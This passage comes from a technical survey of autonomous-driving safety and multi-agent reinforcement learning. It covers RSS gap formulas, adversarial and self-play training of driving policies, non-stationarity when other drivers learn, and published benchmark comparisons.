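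If the gap falls below this, the follower has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The proof is by induction. A collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, and the formula ensures that a follower that responds in time stops before hitting the car ahead. Each unsafe period therefore ends without a crash, and the argument starts again from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to formalize the rules for motion along a lane and prove that they prevent collisions.

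The calculation also takes little compute, because the ego vehicle finds an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and applies the strictest one.

RSS needs no estimate of q, the probability that another driver yields, but it still makes assumptions about other drivers. If the front car in the example hits a wall and stops dead, the follower may need 39.75 m to stop and has only 25.7 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Setting B to infinity would cover that case, but traffic could not flow normally because every car would have to treat the moving car ahead as stationary. The researchers want regulators to set the parameters, since these determine what a driver is entitled to assume about others.

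The limits assumed for each car determine which situations count as dangerous. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) gives the example of a motorway merge in which the merging car must yield. Changing the speed and control limits assumed for each car substantially changes the set of unsafe positions and speeds.

The formula also applies when the ego vehicle cuts in front of another car. In the earlier IDM example, the ego vehicle merged at 8 m/s, 10.5 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and avoided a collision because the simulated car braked at 6.4 m/s². If the human driver behind has a response time of one second and the other values stay the same, the formula requires a gap of 25 m. A policy that had learned to exploit the braking of IDM cars could not make that merge under RSS. But even a 25 m gap is safe only if the driver behind responds within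 a second and brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

### Training against an attacker

Fixed rules restrict the car's actions but don't teach it to drive better. Adversarial training puts a policy in traffic that is trying to make it fail. If J is the ego vehicle's expected total reward, θ the weights of its policy and ψ those of the attacker, the problem is

max over θ of min over ψ of J(θ, ψ)

Adversarial training applies Littman's worst-case principle to neural networks. An attacker without limits would ram the ego vehicle, so the outcome depends heavily on what the designers allow the attacker to do.

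*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a system called ADV-0, whose attacker starts as a network that generates plausible paths for a background vehicle. In theory, the best attacker gives each path y the probability

P_attack(y) ∝ P_traffic(y) · exp(−J(y) / τ)

where P_traffic is the path's probability in ordinary traffic and τ sets how strongly the attacker favours harmful paths. Suppose an aggressive cut-in has a 1 per cent chance in ordinary traffic and costs the ego vehicle one point more than any alternative. With τ at 0.25, its probability rises to about 36 per cent. A path that never occurs in ordinary traffic keeps a probability of zero.

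The generator proposes several paths, and the system estimates how badly the current driving policy would do against each. It then trains the generator to prefer the more harmful path in each pair, with a penalty for moving away from the original traffic model. The system alternates between training the generator and training the driving policy. Because the generator is trained to lower the policy's whole reward, it also learns to make the policy stall at a junction or leave its route without a collision.

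The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them in ordinary replayed traffic and four kinds of adversarial traffic. The competing methods include CAT, an earlier adversarial method that selects attacks by how likely they are to cause a collision.

| Training traffic | Crash rate in ordinary replay | Average crash rate | Average route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
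| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% | 71.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% | 67.6% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 28.7% | 65.0% |
| Replay only | 20.9% | 32.0% | 64.4% |

The policies trained with ADV-0 crashed less often even in ordinary replay, so they learned more than how to survive attacks. They still crashed in about one ordinary scene in six. Fine-tuning two existing planners in the same way reduced their crash rates by 26 and 23 per cent but made them less efficient. Always choosing the most harmful path gave worse results than sampling with a moderate τ, probably because the attacker overwhelmed the driver early in training.

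The ADV-0 paper also proves a lower bound on reward in real traffic, assuming that real traffic stays close to the original traffic model. The bound subtracts a term that grows with the KL divergence between the attacker and that model. With a discount factor of 0.99, the term is the largest possible value multiplied by 140 and by the square root of the divergence. A divergence of 0.01 makes the term 14 times the largest possible value, so the bound is useful only if the attacker hardly differs from the original model.

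*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a planner that already contains a network for predicting other vehicles, and turns that network into the attacker. A label given to the network marks which vehicles should attack. At most two vehicles may attack in any scene, using the same set of movements as normal traffic and subject to feasibility checks. The system measures each attacker's contribution by rerunning the scene with that vehicle behaving normally. It adds a second attacker only when it predicts that the pair will do more damage than one alone.

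The researchers then freeze the attackers and train the planner against them, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes and penalizing any loss of performance in normal traffic. On a set of difficult nuPlan drives, the planner's score in replayed traffic rose from 77.45 to 80.05. On the rarest interPlan scenes, it rose from 34.89 to 40.70. Without the penalty terms for normal traffic, the score on the difficult drives was about the same, but the score on a random set in reactive traffic fell from 90.71 to 88.60.

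Freezing the attackers also made training more reliable. When Nie and colleagues trained both sides in alternation throughout, one run in three failed and the computation more than doubled. They acknowledge that the method offers no formal safety guarantee and doesn't cover every dangerous scenario.

### Hard but solvable

An attacker can stay within the limits of normal traffic and still leave the ego vehicle no safe action. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, point out that such scenes teach a policy very little about which action to choose, since every action ends in a large penalty, and may make it overly cautious. They had a rule-based expert drive through the generated scenes and trained the attacker to favour those the expert could survive. This reduced the number of unsolvable scenes in their test from over 600 to about 20. Combining this with a method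 for choosing scenes that the current policy is likely to fail reduced the training needed by up to 40.6 per cent.

In asymmetric self-play, a second learner decides what is solvable. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, train a teacher and a student. The teacher controls some of the vehicles and tries to make the student crash. It must also show that it could have driven the student's vehicles safely itself. Apart from a term for realism, its reward is

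collisions when the student drives − collisions when the teacher drives

The teacher's reward is the student's failure (1 if it fails, 0 if not) minus the teacher's own, so the teacher gets 1 only for a scene that the student fails and the teacher solves. Easy scenes and scenes that nobody could survive both give 0. The simulator replays the attacking vehicles' actions so that the teacher can't make its own version easier. As the student improves, the teacher has to find new weaknesses.

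Zhang and colleagues trained drivers on motorway recordings and tested them on more than 100 hand-designed emergencies, such as sudden cut-ins and hard braking. Their student driver collided in 8.16 per cent of these cases, compared with 12.65 per cent for a driver trained against conventional attacks and 13.65 per cent for one trained by ordinary self-play. In normal motorway traffic, the student did not collide, while the other two collided in 1.42 and 0.99 per cent of cases respectively.

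They also tried removing the requirement that the teacher solve its own scenes. Collisions in the emergencies fell to 2.14 per cent, compared with 8.78 per cent for the full method in the same experiment. In a test made up only of emergencies, this version would have looked safer than the full method, but its collisions in normal traffic rose from zero to 1.75 per cent because the student made extreme evasive manoeuvres when nothing was wrong.

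### Too cautious to merge

The main objection to planning for the worst is that the car may never get anywhere. In the merge example, a driver who considers only the worst outcome waits for ever. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful driver must find a gap so large that nobody else has to slow down, because such a driver would block traffic in most societies. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) reads their paper as containing a sixth rule, not to wait for ever for a perfect gap.

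Whether an RSS car can follow that rule depends on the parameters. Suppose a driver in a traffic jam moving at 2 m/s has opened a 7 m gap. A 4.5 m car would leave 2.5 m in front and behind combined. With the values used for the cut-in above, the formula requires 4.75 m behind the car alone, so it can't merge. More than half of that distance allows for the driver behind speeding up before reacting. If regulators allow the calculation to assume that this driver won't speed up, the required distance drops to 2.25 m, but the guarantee no longer covers drivers who close the gap on purpose.

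A car can also signal for room before it merges. In the double merge, the "push" option moves the ego vehicle onto the lane marking, where others can see that it is trying to merge, while the fixed constraints keep it from hitting them. If nobody makes room, it can move back. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) proposes that vehicles agree on who goes first, and reports better traffic flow than RSS in simulation at about the same level of safety. This method only works if the other vehicle also negotiates.

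Researchers usually try to keep adversarial training from making policies timid by limiting the attacker or requiring that scenes be solvable. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Policies trained with ADV-0 completed more of their routes than those trained on replay. But when Nie and colleagues tested their planner in normal simulated traffic on the difficult drives, its collision-avoidance score rose from 89.15 to 93.38 while its progress score fell from 87.93 to 83.60. Zhang and colleagues used their teacher to train two complete driving systems that work from simulated laser scans. One avoided every collision but covered 38 per cent less distance than the expert in normal motorway traffic.

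A policy can also become too cautious without training against an attacker. *CounterPlay* reports that a policy trained by ordinary self-play ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of its runs on 1,000 highly interactive tasks. Setting it to drive aggressively raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9, but at-fault collisions also rose, from 3.75 to 4.38 per cent of runs. For each failure in training, the researchers returned to an earlier point, let the policy retry in several driving styles, and trained it on the retries that succeeded without harming anyone else. At its normal setting, the retrained policy scored 66.6, and its at-fault collision rate fell to 2.57 per cent.

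## When other drivers change: non-stationarity in training and on the road

Other drivers' behavior can change both during training and after deployment. In self-play, every other car's policy changes with each update, thousands of times in a few days. After deployment, people may adjust to automated cars, and a rival company may install new software in its fleet. Engineers have to notice these changes before they can respond to them.

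### Why single-agent guarantees lapse

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. With one agent, those estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and gradually reduces how much each new result changes the estimates. Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, point out that this guarantee requires a stationary environment. At the merge, going is worth 101q − 100, where q is the chance that the through car yields. While q keeps changing, the estimate has no fixed value to converge to.

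PPO rests on a different guarantee. For one agent, theorists have proved that

J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4ξγα² / (1 − γ)²

J is the policy's expected return, and L is a prediction of that return from trips driven with the old policy. γ is the discount factor, ξ is the largest possible advantage, and α measures how much the update changes the policy. Because α is squared, the subtracted term shrinks faster than the predicted gain as steps get smaller, so a small enough step in a promising direction must increase the expected return. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) points out that this proof fails when several agents update at once. Part of the change in what an agent encounters then comes from the other agents' updates, which it cannot predict from its own data.

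Many versions of Q-learning reuse old trips from a memory, which also becomes outdated when other drivers change. Suppose the memory holds 10,000 merges from a time when the through car yielded half the time, and the through car has since learned always to yield. Going is worth the risk only if the yield rate exceeds 100/101, so a merging car that averages over the whole memory keeps waiting until about 98 per cent of it is new. The opposite change is more dangerous. If a through car that always yielded starts to hold its speed half the time, the merging car keeps choosing to go for about 200 more merges and crashes in about 100 of them.

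### Two learners at the merge

A short calculation shows how two learners can chase each other. Let p be the probability that the merging car goes. After each round, both cars shift their probabilities towards whichever action currently scores better, by a step size η times the difference in expected reward:

change in p = η(101q − 100)

change in q = η(101p − 1)

Neither probability can leave the range from 0 to 1. The table shows two runs from the same starting point.

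| Update | η = 0.001: car goes / car yields | η = 0.1: car goes / car yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 52% | 50% / 52% |
| 1 | 45% / 57% | 0% / 100% |
| 2 | 41% / 61% | 10% / 90% |
| 3 | 37% / 65% | 0% / 100% |
| 10 | 20% / 85% | 10% / 90% |
| 20 | 14% / 100% | 10% / 90% |
| 885 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

With small steps, both cars first become cautious and then settle on "go and yield". With large steps they never settle, because whenever the merging car always waits and the through car always yields, each has a reason to be bolder. Both become bolder at once, crash in 1 per cent of merges, and become cautious again. Even with small steps, the convention they settle on depends on where they start. If the merging car starts at 48 per cent and the through car at 50, they settle on "wait and hold" instead.

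### Ways to cope with other learners

The simplest response to non-stationarity is to ignore it. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared independent learners, which learn values only for their own actions, with joint-action learners, which also observe the partner's actions and learn a value for every combination. In a game where two agents earned 10 points for choosing matching actions and nothing otherwise, both kinds learned to coordinate within about 50 rounds, and the joint-action learners were only slightly faster. To choose an action, a joint-action learner averages its values using its estimated probabilities of the partner's actions, which gives nearly the same value that an independent learner learns directly.

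Both kinds of learner can settle on a poor convention. In another of their games, each agent has three actions. The agents earn 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. They incur a penalty if one chooses the first and the other chooses the third. With a penalty of 100 and a partner still choosing at random, the first and third actions average −30 and the second averages 0.67. Both agents therefore settle on the second, which gives each a reason to keep choosing it. Two cars that learn to merge by trial and error can become overcautious in the same way.

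As a remedy, Claus and Boutilier made their joint learners optimistic by giving extra weight to how well an action would turn out if the partner matched it. With a penalty of 10, these learners reached the best outcome every time. An independent learner can't use this method because it can't link each reward to the combination of actions that produced it.

A learner can also handle changes in other drivers by forgetting older information. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe WoLF ("win or learn fast"), which learns at different speeds depending on whether the agent is winning or losing. It is designed to converge when both sides use it, but that guarantee doesn't hold against a different kind of learner. PPO forgets in a simpler way, by learning only from trips driven with its current or very recent policy.

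Centralized training gives the critic access to every agent's actions. At the merge, the critic can learn that going is worth 1 when the through car yields and −100 when it holds. Those two values stay correct however often the through car changes its policy. The merging car must still act without access to the through car's action, so its policy still depends on q. Sun and colleagues show that once both kinds of critic have converged, a centralized critic gives the same advantage as an independent one after averaging over the other agents. The extra information can make values easier to learn, but it also makes policy updates noisier. The critic's input also grows with the number of cars. One comparison method in *COIN* (2026), a driving project, gives its critic only the average state of neighbouring cars.

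A driver could instead model the others explicitly. In fictitious play, the oldest version, an agent counts its partner's past actions and assumes they will continue in the same proportions. Suppose a through car has yielded 1,000 times and then starts to hold every time. The merging car keeps merging and crashing until about ten holds have lowered its estimate of the yield rate to 100/101. If it counts only the last 100 merges, it stops after one crash, but it would also stop if a single distracted driver failed to yield. Claus and Boutilier found such limited histories useful in their early experiments.

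The most ambitious method anticipates how the other agent will learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, in which an agent predicts the other's next update and takes into account how its own behaviour would alter that update. For the merging car, with λ as the through car's assumed step size, the rule becomes

change in p = η[(101q − 100) + 10,201·λ·p]

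The added term is never negative, because going teaches the through car to yield. With both probabilities at 50 per cent and λ at 0.001, the ordinary term is −49.5 and the added term is 5.1. The car still becomes more cautious, but more slowly than it would with the ordinary term alone.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Ordinary learners ended up betraying each other, while pairs of LOLA learners came to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move.

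At the merge, LOLA would also push the through car towards holding, since that teaches the merging car to wait. Each car would be bolder because it expected the other to back down. *COLA* (2022) describes this as a general flaw. LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. It can also move agents away from stable outcomes.

### What theorists have proved

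Foerster and colleagues' results are experimental, but Claus and Boutilier proved a convergence theorem for repeated games where all agents receive the same reward. Both independent and joint-action learners reach an equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1, provided that they explore less and less but never stop trying any action. The equilibrium may not be the best one, and Claus and Boutilier warn that convergence may be too slow to be useful in complicated games. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* gives a stronger guarantee for common-interest games with changing states, where its independent learners reach the best outcome for the team.

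Drivers don't share a reward, but their interests may still align, as they do in a potential game. In such a game, when one agent alone changes its policy, its reward changes by exactly as much as a shared function Φ. The merge is a potential game in which Φ is 1 for "go and yield" and for "wait and hold", 0 for "wait and yield", and −99 for "go and hold". If the through car is holding and the merging car switches from waiting to going, the merging car's reward drops from 0 to −100 and Φ drops from 1 to −99. A car that improves its own reward while the other's policy stays fixed therefore also increases Φ. Small policy updates take both cars to a maximum of Φ, but large ones overshoot it.

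*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to games with changing states. It proves that if every agent independently runs policy gradient, they reach policies from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. This takes on the order of 1/ε² updates when agents know their gradients exactly and 1/ε⁶ when they estimate them from samples. The result still holds if the agents' stakes differ by constant factors, as when a crash is worse for one driver than for the other.

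Later work improved on these rates. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves convergence for a variant of policy gradient that was also faster in experiments. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, reduced the sampled rate to 1/ε⁵ for very large state spaces. They also found a class of independent algorithms that converges in both cooperative and zero-sum games, even when the players don't know which kind they are playing.

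It is less clear that a whole drive is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues constructed games in which every state is a potential game but the whole is not, even though the agents want to coordinate. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, look for rewards that would make driving a potential game, with forced motorway merges as their example. In their simplest case, each car's reward and motion depend only on its own state and actions. Their proof treats the other cars' paths as unaffected when one car changes its policy, which holds for cars that ignore one another but not for drivers who react to traffic. Yan and Liu also give conditions meant to accommodate collision avoidance, and report that their trained policy did better than single-agent reinforcement learning on some measures of safety, energy use and comfort.

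### Why independent PPO works anyway

None of these theorems covers PPO with large neural networks in ordinary traffic. Yet GigaFlow and several later self-play projects train competent drivers with PPO, so researchers have tried to explain why it works.

Small policy steps have the most direct experimental support. PPO removes the incentive for an update to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, called the clipping range. With a range of 0.1, an update gains nothing by raising a 50 per cent probability above 55 per cent. Sun and colleagues tested different ranges in StarCraft battles, where a team of up to 27 units shares one reward. A range of 0.1 gave steady improvement and the best results on four maps. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning stalled early, especially with many agents. Larger teams did better with 0.03 to 0.08, because small changes by many agents add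 up. A range of 0.01 made learning too slow in smaller teams.

Sun and colleagues also offer a theorem for teams with a shared reward, but it explains less than the experiments do. For N agents, with α now the total change in all their policies, an agent's improvement is at least

[predicted gain − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The predicted gain is at most 2ξα. With two agents and a discount factor of 0.99, the subtracted term is at least 198 times as large. Smaller steps don't help, because α is not squared here, so both terms shrink at the same rate. The theorem therefore never guarantees an improvement at the discount factors common in driving.

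The StarCraft results may not transfer directly to roads either. Konstantinidis and colleagues successfully trained their simulated drivers with a clipping range of 0.2, although each training round averaged 880 vehicles spread over many scenes. Perhaps each driver interacts with only a few neighbours at a time, so the effective number of agents is small.

A shared network is another possible reason. Konstantinidis and colleagues adopted one to reduce non-stationarity, but they did not compare it with separate networks. The traffic still changes when cars share a network. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), which trains one policy to drive every vehicle, notes that the interactions each vehicle meets change with the policy. Sharing does provide more experience per update, since every car contributes to the same network, and it prevents one car from falling behind the others in training.

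Evidence from outside driving suggests that sharing a policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for independent PPO to learn well. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), independent PPO did well with a separate network for each agent, which the paper attributes partly to PPO's use of fresh data. In *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026), delivery vans shared a policy, but independent PPO failed to learn when to charge them until it was trained first to copy existing behaviour and then against past versions of itself. The vans' decisions were interleaved and the reward covered a whole shift, so it was hard to tell which decision had earned it. A driving policy, by contrast, is usually rewarded for progress or penalised for a collision immediately.

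That leaves the possibility that drivers' rewards mostly align. The potential function explains why this should help, and every driver loses from a crash. Researchers could test this by keeping the simulator and algorithm the same while making the drivers' interests conflict more and more, for example by rewarding them for delaying one another. The comparisons by Yan and Liu do not isolate the effect of aligned rewards.

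An early driving study seemed to count against PPO. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies*, trained six algorithms in the CARLA simulator, with a separate camera-based policy for each car. They tested the policies on five road layouts, with and without traffic. A3C, an older method that runs many copies of a policy in parallel, and TD3, which learns from stored experience, performed best. PPO rarely hit other vehicles, but on four of the five layouts its error rate for hitting roadside objects rose from between 0.2 and 0.4 without traffic to between 0.76 and 0.9 with traffic.

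Sharif and Marijan trained no policy alone for comparison, so their study can't show that other learners caused PPO's failures. PPO also had only 1.3 million training steps, which GigaFlow runs in little more than a second. The newer *DriveZero* experiment includes that comparison. Its self-play variants averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 points over six tests, about the same as the policy that learned alone, although the self-play variants had twice as many updates. Other learners evidently did not prevent PPO from learning in that experiment.

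### When drivers change on the road

After deployment, the ego vehicle's policy usually stays fixed between software releases, while the people around it may learn. Valiente and colleagues write that human drivers don't necessarily follow a stationary policy and that they change their policies in real time in response to other vehicles. They assume this rather than measure it. Their claim also conflates reacting to other vehicles with changing policy. A driver's policy has changed only if the driver would have responded differently to the same manoeuvre earlier, say a month ago.

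To measure such a change, researchers would need to watch comparable encounters before and after people get used to automated cars, with a control group that meets only human drivers. They would also need many encounters, because at the merge a fall in the yield rate from 99.5 to 99.0 per cent is enough to make going the wrong choice. Detecting that fall by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect) takes about 4,700 merges in each period. An experiment in which 50 people each merge ten times could detect only a much larger shift.

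Retraining is fast by comparison. Konstantinidis and colleagues needed 43 hours on one graphics processor, and GigaFlow's full run took under ten days. If the yield rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point per month, it would take about five months to cross the threshold, which leaves time for many training runs. A fleet that records 1,000 comparable merges a day would take five days to collect the 4,700 it needs after the change, while one that records ten a day would take more than a year. Validation may take longer still if, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue, road testing has to start again after every change.

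A rival fleet can change much faster than people do. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish opponents who adapt slowly from those who switch abruptly, and a software update is an abrupt switch. Suppose one car in five on a road belongs to a company whose cars always yield, and an overnight update makes them stop yielding. The overall yield rate drops by 20 percentage points before the morning rush, so even a 43-hour training run would finish too late.

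Padakandla and colleagues designed an algorithm for environments that change abruptly. It monitors states and rewards for signs of a switch and keeps a separate policy for each version of the environment. If traffic alternates between two patterns, the algorithm returns to the policy it learned earlier instead of starting again. They tested it on problems such as traffic signal control, where a wrong choice causes delays. The method assumes that the pattern of changes is known in advance, which is unlikely for a competitor's software. An automated car would also have to detect the switch from a safer signal than collisions, such as how early other cars begin to slow down.

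Automated cars may cause some of the change themselves. If they always wait at merges, a through driver who used to slow down for them does better by holding speed. New recordings will then show fewer drivers yielding, and retraining a policy on them will favor waiting even more.

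## Does training among learning drivers beat training among fixed ones?

Independent PPO can train a competent driver either among other learners or among recorded and IDM cars. A fair comparison would train the same policy in both kinds of traffic, keep everything else equal, and test the results in traffic that favours neither. No experiment so far has done all of this. The closest one showed almost no difference. Another showed a large gain for multi-agent training, but it tested each policy among copies of itself.

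### The two nuPlan tests

The closest match uses nuPlan's two tests, one with replayed traffic and one in which IDM drives the other vehicles from their recorded starting positions and speeds. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recordings in both tests, so they never wait for the ego vehicle.

Both tests have limits. *DriveZero* reports that the human driver's recorded path scores far better among replayed cars than among IDM cars, both on Val14 (93.53 versus 80.32) and on Test14-random.

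The recorded human path scores high in replay partly because the other drivers had already made room for the human, and they repeat those movements. A planner that enters the junction two seconds earlier gets no such help, even if its choice is sensible. DriveRL, Xiaomi's policy, beats the recorded path by 1.6 points among replayed cars and by 13.9 among IDM cars, but much of the larger lead is due to the recorded path being unable to respond to anything.

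Changing the traffic can also reverse the ranking of two planners. On the Test14-hard set, the rule-based PDM-Closed outscores the imitation planner PlanTF 75.19 to 60.34 among IDM cars. In the learned traffic of *nuPlan-R*, PlanTF outscores PDM-Closed 73.41 to 67.33.

### DriveRL with and without self-play

Xiaomi's engineers trained a standard version of DriveRL as the only learner among replayed and IDM cars. They also trained four self-play variants, in which the policy drove up to ten of those cars as well as its own. Some variants included perturbations (gaps in the observed history, noise in the car's motion and sudden braking ahead), and some included data augmentation, which artificially varies the training examples.

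The first two columns below each average the scores on Val14, Test14-hard and Test14-random.

| Training | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | Mean of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle only | 93.21 | 92.81 | 93.01 |
| Self-play | 93.39 | 92.84 | 93.11 |
| Self-play, perturbations and augmentation | 92.66 | 92.14 | 92.40 |
| Self-play, perturbations | 92.58 | 91.99 | 92.29 |
| Self-play, augmentation | 92.30 | 92.17 | 92.24 |

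The best self-play variant leads by 0.1 points, and the other three trail by 0.6 to 0.8. Its largest lead in any one test is 0.63 points, among IDM cars on Test14-random. That set has only 261 drives, so improving two of them from 0 to 97 points would raise the average by 0.74, more than the entire lead. Picking the best of four self-play runs, and the best saved version of each, also favours self-play.

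The amount of training also differed. The standard version ran 196,608 worlds at once for 2,400 updates, and the self-play versions ran 49,152 worlds for 4,800 updates. Each update covered 110 steps of 0.2 seconds, so the standard version trained for about 330 simulated years and each self-play version for about 165. But a self-play world can contain 11 cars driven by the policy. If all of them contributed experience, the self-play policy learned from up to 1,800 years of driving, more than five times the standard version's total. The perturbations also differed, since the standard version trained with sudden braking ahead and the best self-play variant did not.

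The engineers call the benefit of self-play on nuPlan small and attribute this to the benchmark, where interacting naturally with IDM cars doesn't improve the score. However, three of the six tests contain no IDM cars. The argument may still hold more broadly, because negotiating well with replayed cars doesn't improve the score either. If so, nuPlan scores can't show whether self-play taught DriveRL to negotiate.

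A benchmark can miss an improvement. In a separate experiment, the engineers added a reward for obeying red lights. Violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, yet all six nuPlan scores went down because its scoring doesn't count stopping at a red light. The violation rate revealed the benefit in that experiment, but the engineers offer no such second measure for self-play.

Xiaomi's engineers still chose self-play for the road. They trained the self-play version on the company's own driving logs, using them only for starting scenes and goals, and put it on a small fleet of cars. The evidence in *DriveZero* is a demonstration on a crowded urban road, with a video. The engineers give no results for a car trained without self-play and no rate of collisions or human takeovers. They also trained the deployed policy with imperfect sensor data and extensive random variation, either of which could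 have helped it cope with real traffic. They chose self-play because real drivers respond to other cars, unlike recorded ones. That reasoning is sensible, but their published results don't test it.

Comparing separate projects doesn't settle the question, but it shows that training in fixed traffic is enough for a top nuPlan score. The standard version of DriveRL, trained in fixed traffic, scores 94.25 on the reactive Val14 test, slightly more than the 93.8 GigaFlow reached by self-play alone.

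### HAD-Gen and its test among copies

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *HAD-Gen*. To simulate motorway traffic for testing automated cars, they sorted drivers in drone recordings into cautious, normal and aggressive, according to how much time they spent close to the car ahead or closing in on it quickly. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward for each style. Only seven vehicles counted as aggressive, compared with 7,776 normal and 2,297 cautious ones, so the aggressive reward was estimated from very little data.

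The team trained a policy for each style in two ways. In log-replay training, the policy drives one car while the others follow their recordings, except that IDM takes over any car that gets too close to the policy's car. In self-replay training, the policy drives every car and learns from all of them. The team trained on 11 recordings and tested on two more from the same map. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that reached their goal, left the road or collided.

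| Policy | Training | Reached goal | Left road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Log-replay | 63.80 | 22.81 | 13.34 |
| Normal | Self-replay | 90.96 | 2.08 | 6.91 |
| Cautious | Log-replay | 63.77 | 21.95 | 14.23 |
| Cautious | Self-replay | 85.08 | 11.62 | 3.22 |
| Aggressive | Log-replay | 53.81 | 30.54 | 15.65 |
| Aggressive | Self-replay | 76.64 | 9.70 | 13.61 |

The normal policy gained 27 percentage points, mostly by staying on the road. The share of vehicles leaving the road fell by 20.7 points, and the share colliding fell by 6.4. Staying on the road accounts for about nine-tenths of the aggressive policy's gain, while the cautious policy gained about equally from staying on the road and from avoiding collisions. Keeping to a motorway lane depends little on how well other drivers negotiate, so a likelier explanation for the gains in staying on the road is that a policy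 driving every car gets far more experience per simulated second, from many more speeds and lane positions.

The test also favours the policy trained by self-replay, because a single policy controls every car, as in its training. The policy trained by log-replay has never driven among copies of itself before. More than a third of those copies crash or leave the road, so each car also faces worse traffic than its self-replay counterpart. The test is reasonable for a traffic simulator, where one model may drive every car, but it is weak evidence about how an ego vehicle would drive among unfamiliar drivers.

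*Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2024), an earlier study of simulated motorway drivers, compares models that controlled every car in training with models that controlled one car among replayed ones. The models trained among replayed cars did worse when the models drove every car in the test, but about equally well when each model drove a single car among replayed ones, a test that HAD-Gen lacks. These models learned largely by imitation, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Still, HAD-Gen's gain could also shrink if its policies had to drive one car among recordings.

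Whether self-play beats training among fixed traffic may also depend on the kind of fixed traffic. *Waymax* (2023) trained a reinforcement learning policy among IDM cars and found that it collided over four times as often when tested among replayed cars as among IDM cars. Training among replayed cars worked better. The paper suggests that the policy trained among IDM cars may have learned to exploit that easier traffic.

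### Learning partners or merely capable ones

In self-play, the surrounding cars can do more than IDM cars, such as change lanes, and they also keep learning. An experiment in *CounterPlay* bears on whether the continued learning matters. *CounterPlay* took a policy already trained by self-play for 100 billion steps and trained it for another billion. The current policy drove all the cars in one version of the experiment, while in the other, frozen copies saved earlier in training drove some of them. The researchers ran each version three times and tested the resulting policies in eight kinds of frozen traffic.

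On the highly interactive tasks, the policy scored 58.69 after training with current copies of itself and 58.68 when some of the copies were frozen. On randomly chosen tasks, the scores were 68.20 and 68.34. This comparison is cleaner than Xiaomi's because it used equal budgets and repeated runs, but it is also narrower. The extra billion steps were only 1 per cent of the original training, and the frozen cars probably drove much like the current policy. The result leaves open whether partners need to keep learning earlier in training, when the policy's behaviour is still taking shape.

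The policy did have room to improve, since *CounterPlay*'s method of retrying failed drives raised the interactive score by about eight points with the same budget.

### Simulated neighbours that copied the recording

Yadav and colleagues found little difference between training among replayed cars and training among simulated ones, but their simulated cars hardly reacted, so the result doesn't show that reactive traffic is unnecessary. The researchers had given the prediction network each car's final position in the recording to keep the cars from drifting into arbitrary manoeuvres, and the network relied too heavily on those positions.

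When the ego vehicle replanned every half second, its collision rate was 3.35 per cent after training with simulated neighbours and 3.08 per cent after training with replayed ones, a difference within the variation between runs. The simulated neighbours behaved almost the same as the replayed ones, and the researchers say the experiment does not show that replay is as good as genuinely reactive traffic.

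Even responsive neighbours might have made little difference, because the network was trained to imitate the recorded human path whatever the neighbours did, and the neighbours in the test replayed their recordings. The attempt does show a practical problem in building reactive traffic from data. Tying simulated drivers closely to a recording keeps them plausible but leaves them little freedom to respond.

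### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Both policies should have the same network, starting scenes, perturbations and reward. The reward should be based on progress and safe driving, which works in either kind of traffic, rather than on matching a recorded human path, as in DriveMLP.

Equal computation is harder to define, as the DriveRL figures show. Researchers could give both methods the same processor time, which is what an engineer pays for, and let self-play train on all the extra experience it collects. Comparing that self-play run with a second one that learned only from the ego vehicle's experience would show how much of any gain came from the learning traffic and how much from the extra data.

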